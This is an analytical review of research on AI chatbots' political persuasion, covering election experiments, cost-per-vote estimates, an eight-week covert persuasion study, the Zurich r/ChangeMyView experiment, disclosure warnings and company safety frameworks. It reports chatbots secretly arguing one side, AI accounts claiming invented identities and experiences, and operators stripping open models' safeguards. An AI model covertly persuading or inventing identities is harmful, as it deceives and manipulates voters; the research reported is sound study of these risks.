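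About 84 per cent of participants answered again an average of 41 days later, and roughly a third of the effect on candidate preference remained. The researchers had told participants about the experiment before the election to avoid influencing real votes, and therefore could not measure whether anyone voted differently.

The effects were much larger in the other contests:

| Contest | Participants | Shift |
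|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.51 or 2.3 towards Trump, among the other candidate's supporters |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points among opponents |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points among opponents |
| Massachusetts measure on psychedelics, 2024 | 501 | About 10 to 23 points, depending on the group |

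In Canada and Poland, stated votes also shifted by about 10 percentage points among people who had not supported the model's candidate.

Lin and colleagues used these two countries to test what made the models persuasive. Forbidding the model to use facts cut its effect by more than half in Canada and significantly reduced it in Poland. But preventing the model from tailoring its arguments to Polish participants, or giving it no detailed advice on how to persuade, made little difference.

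A referee objected that the prompt forbade rationality, critical thinking and counterevidence as well as facts, and called this "extremely lobotomizing". The researchers replied that the models mostly told stories instead. The result is good evidence that models need facts and reasoning to persuade voters, but it does not separate the effects of the two.

Combining these results with the cost of an unpaid conversation on Meta gives a rough price for a vote. If a third of the 2.13-point gain for Harris lasted until polling day, a hundred conversations would win 0.7 votes, and each vote would cost about $500. With the 10-point effect in Canada and Poland, a vote would cost about $110 if a third of the effect also lasted and the campaign could recruit only people who opposed its candidate. Recruiting them would be difficult, since people have little reason to seek out a chatbot that supports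 a candidate they dislike.

### Why well-known candidates are harder to promote

Lin and colleagues suggested that Americans moved less because they had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. A simple model shows why this would matter. Suppose that someone's opinion is the average of *k* equally important pieces of information. One new piece then changes it by

(new information − current opinion) ÷ (*k* + 1)

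If the current opinion is 40 and the new information points to 100, someone who knows five things about the subject moves 10 points, while someone who knows 59 moves 1. Facts about an obscure infrastructure policy may be among the first a participant has heard, but almost every participant has already heard of Trump.

This explanation fits the large effect on the Massachusetts ballot measure, which was less familiar than a presidential candidate. It may also fit Canada, where Mark Carney had led the Liberal Party for less than two months. But the Canadian and Polish elections were prominent too, so prominence alone cannot explain the difference.

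The party loyalties that Argyle described are another likely reason. A referee also suggested that persuasion may work differently where voters have more than two parties to choose from. Many American participants started at 0 or 100 on the scale, which left no room to move towards their own candidate. That reduces the average effect, but it cannot explain why opponents moved so little.

### Small net effects and close races

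Sceptics expect little change in election results. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argued that fears about AI are likely to be exaggerated, because most people will continue to consume little political news and lasting changes of opinion are hard to produce at scale. Chen and colleagues likewise concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods of mass persuasion, though they expected the risk to grow. The sceptics' case is also stronger because opposing campaigns may cancel out much of each other's effect.

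Vargiu and Nai noted, however, that even the modest shifts produced by advertising can matter a great deal in close races. The political scientist Michael Tomz made the same point to Stanford's research institute HAI, and added that AI makes it possible to repeat propaganda at almost no cost. Little-known contests may offer the best opportunities for persuasion, since voters have heard less about the choices and the other side may not be campaigning at all.

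Chen and colleagues' figures help to show how close an election would have to be for a chatbot campaign to change the result. Suppose a campaign shows its invitation to every voter, 0.9 per cent of them talk with the chatbot, and 5 per cent of those change their vote. That is 0.045 per cent of all voters, and each one who switches between two candidates changes the margin by two votes. The campaign could therefore overturn a lead of at most 0.09 percentage points, and very few elections are that close.

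If 10 per cent of voters talked with the chatbot, the same effect could overturn a lead of one percentage point, which is much more common. This difficulty remains in a small electorate, because a local campaign needs fewer votes but also has fewer people to invite. The disagreement between sceptics and others therefore depends largely on how many people would talk with a political chatbot without being paid, which the AI Security Institute acknowledges is still unclear.

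## Evidence from ordinary use and real campaigns, 2024 to 2026

Fewer than 1% of people who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement went on to discuss politics with the researchers' chatbot. But many people ask chatbots about politics without being invited to. They choose the subject and usually want information, not an argument. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers surveyed these users, hid political arguments in everyday chatbot conversations and posted AI-written replies on an online forum. During the same period, American campaigns began using AI to exchange text messages with voters.

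### How many voters asked a chatbot

The institute's researchers surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) reported that 32 per cent of chatbot users had asked about politics or current affairs. They estimated that this group made up "as many as" 13 per cent of eligible voters. The institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* gives the figure as "around one in eight voters".

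The true share may be lower. When the researchers asked which sources people had used to find out about British politics, only 9 per cent chose AI chatbots, compared with 54 per cent for television, 36 per cent for social media and 29 per cent for internet search. The higher figure comes from a question about whether people had asked a chatbot for information or advice on "UK current affairs or political issues", which could include a query about interest rates unrelated to voting. Both questions covered the previous four weeks, although the article's abstract refers to the week before the election.

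Among people who had used chatbots for political information, 89 per cent found them useful and 87 per cent found them accurate. Just under half said chatbots had influenced their perspective. This is weak evidence of persuasion, because people cannot know what they would have thought without the chatbot.

American figures from 2026 are similar. In a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15 per cent planned to seek political information from chatbots (Caucus AI, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). Many more were likely to see the AI-written summaries Google shows with search results. Just before the midterm elections, McQue reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026).

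### Chatbots compared with internet search

Luettgau and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,147 people in Britain to test whether getting information from chatbots leaves people misinformed. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Mistral model.

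People became better informed whether they did their research with chatbots or with search. The gap between their belief in true statements and their belief in false ones widened by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 0.32). The gain was 0.02 larger with chatbots than with search (−0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

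The data do not quite establish Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that the two tools were equally good. They had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. Showing equivalence would require the whole interval for the difference to fall within that range, but it extends beyond both ends. Chatbots could have produced anywhere from about a third less learning than search to about one and a half times as much. The experiment does make it unlikely that using these chatbots left people worse informed than doing no research.

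In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to agree with the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a side chosen at random. Neither instruction changed how much people learned, compared with GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour. This may still be consistent with the institute's other experiments, in which GPT-4o moved opinions by more than 8 pp, because the researchers were measuring whether people could tell true statements from false ones. When arguing for a random side, GPT-4o would have pulled some participants towards the truth and others away from it, so the average could have stayed the same even if it persuaded both groups.

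After researching a topic, participants also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. If the researchers had tested only chatbots, they might have attributed the shift to AI.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) provides stronger evidence that ordinary answers persuade little. Models told to argue for a side were clearly persuasive, but when people simply sought information from the models, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Its confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as important.

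These findings may not hold for newer products. Luettgau and colleagues did not test chatbots that search the web or models known for a strong political bias. Search engines also now include AI summaries, which makes them more like chatbots.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot could make it favour one side without telling users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of this in a pre-registered experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used the unmodified chatbot. A third did too, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

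| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a yes/no question about the policy (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The open conversation shows that these participants could be persuaded on this policy. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, 0.36 standard deviations is 9 points, close to what the leading models achieved in the British experiments of early 2025. The 21 percentage point figure is larger because it counts people who changed their answer to a yes/no question, and a modest change in attitude is enough to change the answer of someone who was nearly undecided.

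The covert effect may have been zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, and adjusting for earlier opinions would reduce it. Even at the top of that margin, the covert effect would be about 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect of the open conversation.

One likely reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject. People use chatbots for recipes, homework and work emails, and many may never have mentioned the policy. Suppose that the covert arguments worked as well as the open conversation but reached only 9 per cent of participants. The average effect would then be

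0.09 × 0.36 ≈ 0.032 standard deviations

which almost matches the result. But the subject might instead have come up for half the participants, with each covert argument having about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. That would produce nearly the same average. The two explanations have different implications. If the subject rarely came up, a chatbot that raised it more often could be much more persuasive, though users would also be more likely to notice.

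There are also reasons to expect a covert argument to be weaker. The most persuasive conversations in the British experiments contained more than twenty factual claims, and a chatbot that answered a passing question about taxes with twenty claims for one side would make its bias obvious. Arguments from the early weeks also had time to fade, while the open conversation came after the period of ordinary use.

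Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment supports this conclusion for one policy over eight weeks. It did not test a chatbot that covertly promoted a candidate in the last days of a campaign, when more users would be asking about the election.

### AI accounts on Reddit

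Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView without revealing that AI had written them. On this Reddit forum, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of the experiment, describes the procedure. For each post, AI wrote 16 possible replies, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content. Chance decided which of three versions of the AI answered each post:

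| Source of reply | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal details about the user | 18% (13 to 25) |
| AI with only the post itself | 17% (12 to 23) |
| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9% (5 to 14) |
| Human members | 3% (2 to 3) |

The comparison between the first two versions is the most reliable result, and it matches the institute's finding that personal details add little. Training on successful replies did not help either, much as fine-tuning on successful conversations had helped little in the British study.

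The sixfold advantage over humans is less certain, because the researchers did not assign posts at random to AI or human replies. They answered only posts that required no knowledge of events after 2023. They also discarded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If the three versions answered equal numbers of the remaining posts, about 15 per cent of AI replies earned a delta. If none of the replies to deleted posts would have earned one, the rate falls to about 7 per cent, still more than twice the human rate. AI probably did better than the typical member, but by an uncertain margin.

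Some of the AI's success may have come from lying about who it was. Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI's comments, released by the forum's moderators. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history, in 43 per cent of them and appealed to first-hand experience in 65 per cent. The experiment cannot separate the effect of these inventions from that of the arguments. In the British experiments, invented stories gave models no advantage, but those participants knew they might be talking with an AI.

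The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the people on the forum had not consented to it. The researchers had also used AI to infer users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. They told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The team's preprint disappeared from public view, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Jaidka and Ahmed call the experiment "discontinued", but by their own chronology it had already ended when the objections came, and the objections stopped its publication. The released comments are not labelled with the version of the AI that wrote them, so outsiders cannot use them to check the researchers'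 comparison between versions.

Even if the experiment had been more ethical, it would have provided little evidence about ordinary voters. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, which most people who see a political advertisement have not done. A delta also records only that a reply changed someone's view in some respect, not how much or for how long.

### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

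American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, earlier research has found that text conversations between volunteers and voters can measurably affect what voters do. In 2026, a growing number of campaigns let AI hold such conversations.

One example in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* is Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia. Parsi called himself "personally pretty against AI" but decided to use chatbots to text voters, as another way to make people feel that the campaign was listening. Campaigns give these chatbots approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The chatbots record what voters care about, and some also try to change their minds.

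CBS News reported that they can hold thousands of conversations in a day. That figure measures capacity, which a company selling the service has an incentive to advertise. It does not show how many voters reply, how many of those already support the candidate, or what they would have thought without the conversation. To measure persuasion, a campaign would need a randomly chosen control group and a later survey. It could measure the effect on turnout more easily, because public records in the United States show who voted, though not for whom.

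None of the field research described here measured votes. The reports of AI texting show that campaigns use it but do not estimate its effect.

Tadepalli argued in November 2026 that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to the real world. He reasoned that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now. This is a good argument against very large effects but a weaker one against small effects, because nobody could detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point in an election result without a control group.

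### Finding people who will listen

Tadepalli's essay is subtitled "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". The evidence generally supports this, but there is less of it than there seems to be. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in Science, stated that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. This figure appears to come from Chen and colleagues' small trial, where the count was 73 of 8,253, rather than from an independent source. It also doesn't show that everyone else was unwilling, since many people scroll past advertisements without reading them. People might reply more or less often to a text from a local candidate.

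How a campaign describes its chatbot's purpose may also affect how people respond. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, British participants were less interested in a conversation meant to persuade them than in one meant to inform them. Americans' interest did not clearly fall, but people in both countries found openly persuasive outreach less acceptable and trusted the organisation behind it less. Campaigns therefore have a reason to present their chatbots as sources of information, which is also what people usually want from them.

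The covert experiment shows how much an existing audience is worth. If 0.9 per cent of the people who see an invitation accept it, and the conversation then moves 21 in every hundred of them, the average effect on everyone who saw the invitation is

0.009 × 21 ≈ 0.19 pp

The covert chatbot moved its users by about 1 percentage point on average, five times as much, even though it was far less persuasive than an open conversation. This comparison combines different people and policies, and the covert effect may have been zero. If the effect was real, a company with 100 million users could change about a million people's answers to a question like this without asking any of them to debate it.

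## Tests of warnings and disclosure, and what policymakers and developers did with the findings

If chatbots can shift opinions, one easy way to protect people is to show them a warning or disclosure before they read or reply. Researchers have tested three such messages: that an AI wrote the text, that the chatbot is trying to change the reader's mind, and that chatbots in general can be instructed to persuade.

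### Labelling a message as AI-generated

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested authorship labels on written messages with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants were randomly told that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its author.

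Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The increase was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95 per cent interval from 1.73 smaller to 1.96 larger), so the label is unlikely to have removed as much as a fifth of it. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (from 2.89 smaller to 0.80 larger), but this difference was not significant. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

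Earlier research had given more reason to expect labels to work. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI than when they were labeled as coming from humans. But the experiment measured how persuasive people found the arguments, not whether the arguments changed their opinions.

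Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, so that the messages would persuade people and a label could reduce that effect. They used only one message per policy, and their label called the AI an "expert", which may have reassured readers more than "AI-generated" alone would have.

### Stating what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr later tested the bare label in conversation in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, published in August 2026. They reused much of the institute's 2025 design with 1,500 British adults. They took 60 policy statements from the institute's set, four from each of its 15 policy areas, favouring those on which the 2025 models had been most persuasive. In each conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra argued for one of these statements on behalf of an unnamed campaign, using the institute's information prompt. The chatbot's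 server received no information about which disclosure a participant had seen, so the model could not adapt to it.

| Disclosure | What participants saw | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 |
| AI label | A card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge, which they had to keep open for ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 |
| AI label and intent | The same card, plus the chatbot's goal, the policy it would argue for, its method, and its instruction to hide the goal | 6.3 |

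After adjustment for initial opinions, the AI label changed the shift by only 0.06 points (90 per cent interval −1.97 to 2.08). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 3.7 points as negligible. The whole interval falls within that limit, which is good evidence that the label made no important difference. Stating the intent as well reduced the shift by 6.83 points (4.40 to 9.26). The reduction appeared for both the more persuadable and the less persuadable half of the statements.

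The intent disclosure therefore halved the shift but may not have exactly halved persuasion. The experiment had no group that talked about something else, so all three figures include any change that would have happened anyway. If that change was one point, the persuasive effect fell from 11.6 to 5.3 points, or by slightly more than half. But persuasion may have fallen by less than half, because people who have just read that a chatbot is intended to change their minds may be reluctant to admit that it did.

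Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the plain label failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. Even without it, 98 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had talked with an AI, and 29.5 per cent remembered a label they had never seen. This explains their own result but not the one for written messages. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, only 31 per cent of participants who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. Many of those who did see a label therefore learned something from it, but it still made no clear difference.

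A better explanation for both results is that a source label and an intent label give people different reasons for doubt. An argument for paying student athletes is no weaker because a machine wrote it, but people who learn that the machine was instructed to persuade them have reason to ask what it left out. Participants who read the intent disclosure reported arguing back in their heads more, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. In the chat, 15.5 per cent of them openly disagreed at least once, compared with 7.1 per cent of those who saw no disclosure. They were not significantly angrier, and they did not leave sooner. However, participants answered the question about arguing back only after giving their final opinions, so their answers cannot prove that resistance caused the smaller shift.

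The card also combined several pieces of information, including that the chatbot had a goal and that it would hide it. Learning about the concealment may have damaged trust more than learning about the goal. If so, a campaign whose chatbot stated its aim openly might lose less trust.

European law requires only the less effective kind of disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking with an AI, but not what the AI is trying to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which do not cover chatbots but require advertisers to identify an advertisement as political and name its sponsor.

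### A general warning

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that could be given without knowing a particular chatbot's purpose. Before the conversation, participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they sometimes make honest mistakes, and that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue.

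The researchers ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people, and the outcome combined four opinion ratings with a choice between two charities. The warning reduced the shift by 1.81 points (0.74 to 2.89). In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions with 1,216 people. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance (the interval ran from a 6.51-point reduction to a 0.04-point increase). A third group was also told which side the model would take, which reduced the shift by a similar 3.50 points, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of a few points between the two warnings.

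Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimated that warnings cut opinion change by 48 per cent (37 to 59). The average reduction was 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40), only about a quarter of the average shift without a warning, 8.42 points. The averages weight the topics differently, so a quarter is not a competing estimate, but the difference between a quarter and a half shows that the result depends on how one combines the experiments. It is safer to conclude that the warning helped than to say by what percentage.

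A warning would do harm if it made people disbelieve AI when it was right. Participants' general trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, but the change was not statistically significant (the interval ran from a 2.35-point fall to a 0.69-point rise). The researchers did not test whether people became less willing to accept accurate information, and they call for research on whether warnings make people more discerning or just more sceptical.

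Almost all of the chatbot's claims in the British experiment were accurate, so the intent disclosure mostly made people less responsive to arguments built on accurate claims. That may be desirable, because accurate claims can be one-sided, but it would be a drawback if a health service were using the chatbot to explain a vaccine's benefits. People rarely notice false claims during a conversation, so a warning is unlikely to make them reject only the false ones.

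### What the institute recommended

The institute's 2025 study did not test warnings. Participants knew they might talk with an AI, but the models hid their aim, so the study resembles the AI-label condition more than the intent condition. A rule requiring campaigns to state their chatbots' purpose could therefore make real-world effects smaller than those the study measured.

In its account of the study, the AI Security Institute called for robust evaluation standards, transparency about how companies train models, and care with any training that might affect a model's influence or truthfulness. It also called for continued monitoring of persuasion in new models and safeguards for users and democratic processes. It proposed no specific law, label or limit on persuasiveness. The evidence most directly supports the request for transparency about training, because one release of GPT-4o was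 much more persuasive than another and outsiders could not find out why.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also summarised the findings for a wider readership in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The report covers two years of tests on subjects from cyber-attacks to self-replication. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* says the report aims to promote "a shared understanding among governments, industry, and the public". The report treats persuasion as one of three effects on society, alongside emotional dependence and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. It concludes that models are becoming more persuasive, but that early research suggests this has not yet increased belief in misinformation in the real world.

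The reassuring half of that conclusion rests on the institute's comparison of chatbots with internet search, in which ordinary chatbots answered people's questions. That experiment provides little evidence about chatbots built to persuade. AISI calls the question open and notes that other studies found otherwise.

The alarming half of the summary is too simple in places. According to the report, persuasiveness increases with scale for both the researchers' own models and commercial ones, but the underlying study found no reliable trend among commercial models. The report also lists scale among the things that can make models less accurate, although the larger of the researchers' own models were more accurate than the smaller ones. A policymaker who read only the summary might worry too much about size and too little about post-training, which the report says elsewhere matters more.

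### Whether OpenAI still tracks persuasion

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each from "low" to "critical".

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appeared on 15 April 2025, two days before the institute began Study 3. It tracks three areas of capability, which no longer include persuasion, and does not list persuasion among its "research categories", which cover possible future threats. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of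 misuse.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected to the removal of persuasion. Thezvi had considered its inclusion a strength of the first version that other companies' frameworks lacked. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators, or as one for its usage rules. OpenAI made the change months before *Science* published the institute's results, so it was not responding to them.

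In May 2026, OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said the document shows how its practices fit new legal requirements, including a Californian law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The framework defines three levels of capability for cyber-attacks, with examples of each, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand.

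Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because of its models' hacking abilities. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version as the one in force. At that point, OpenAI therefore recognised manipulation as a risk in its legal compliance document but had no threshold for when a model would count as too persuasive.

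There is a reasonable case for monitoring for misuse, because the harm from an influence operation depends on its audience, accounts and coordination, which a test before release cannot measure. But a company that only monitors for misuse would not learn whether a new release is much more persuasive than the last one. To find out, it would have to run an experiment on people, as the institute did.

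### Operators who will not cooperate

In the British experiment, the researchers wrote the disclosure and made sure everyone saw it. In a real campaign, this would be up to the chatbot's operators, who would have reasons not to disclose their intent. Participants who read the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, with both ratings shifting by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Operators could also state a false purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

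Such rules could work for political parties, charities and chatbot companies, which regulators can identify and locate. They would do little about a covert operator using an open model, who would not disclose an intention to deceive. According to AISI, that operator can remove the model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Even a small open model can become highly persuasive with the right training.

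A general warning has an advantage here because a school, broadcaster or electoral authority could give it without the operator's help. But Orchinik and Rand's participants read theirs just before a conversation with an AI, and they knew it was an AI. Someone who read the same warning months earlier, and is now arguing with an account that claims to belong to a neighbour, would have to suspect that the account is run by an AI before the warning could help.
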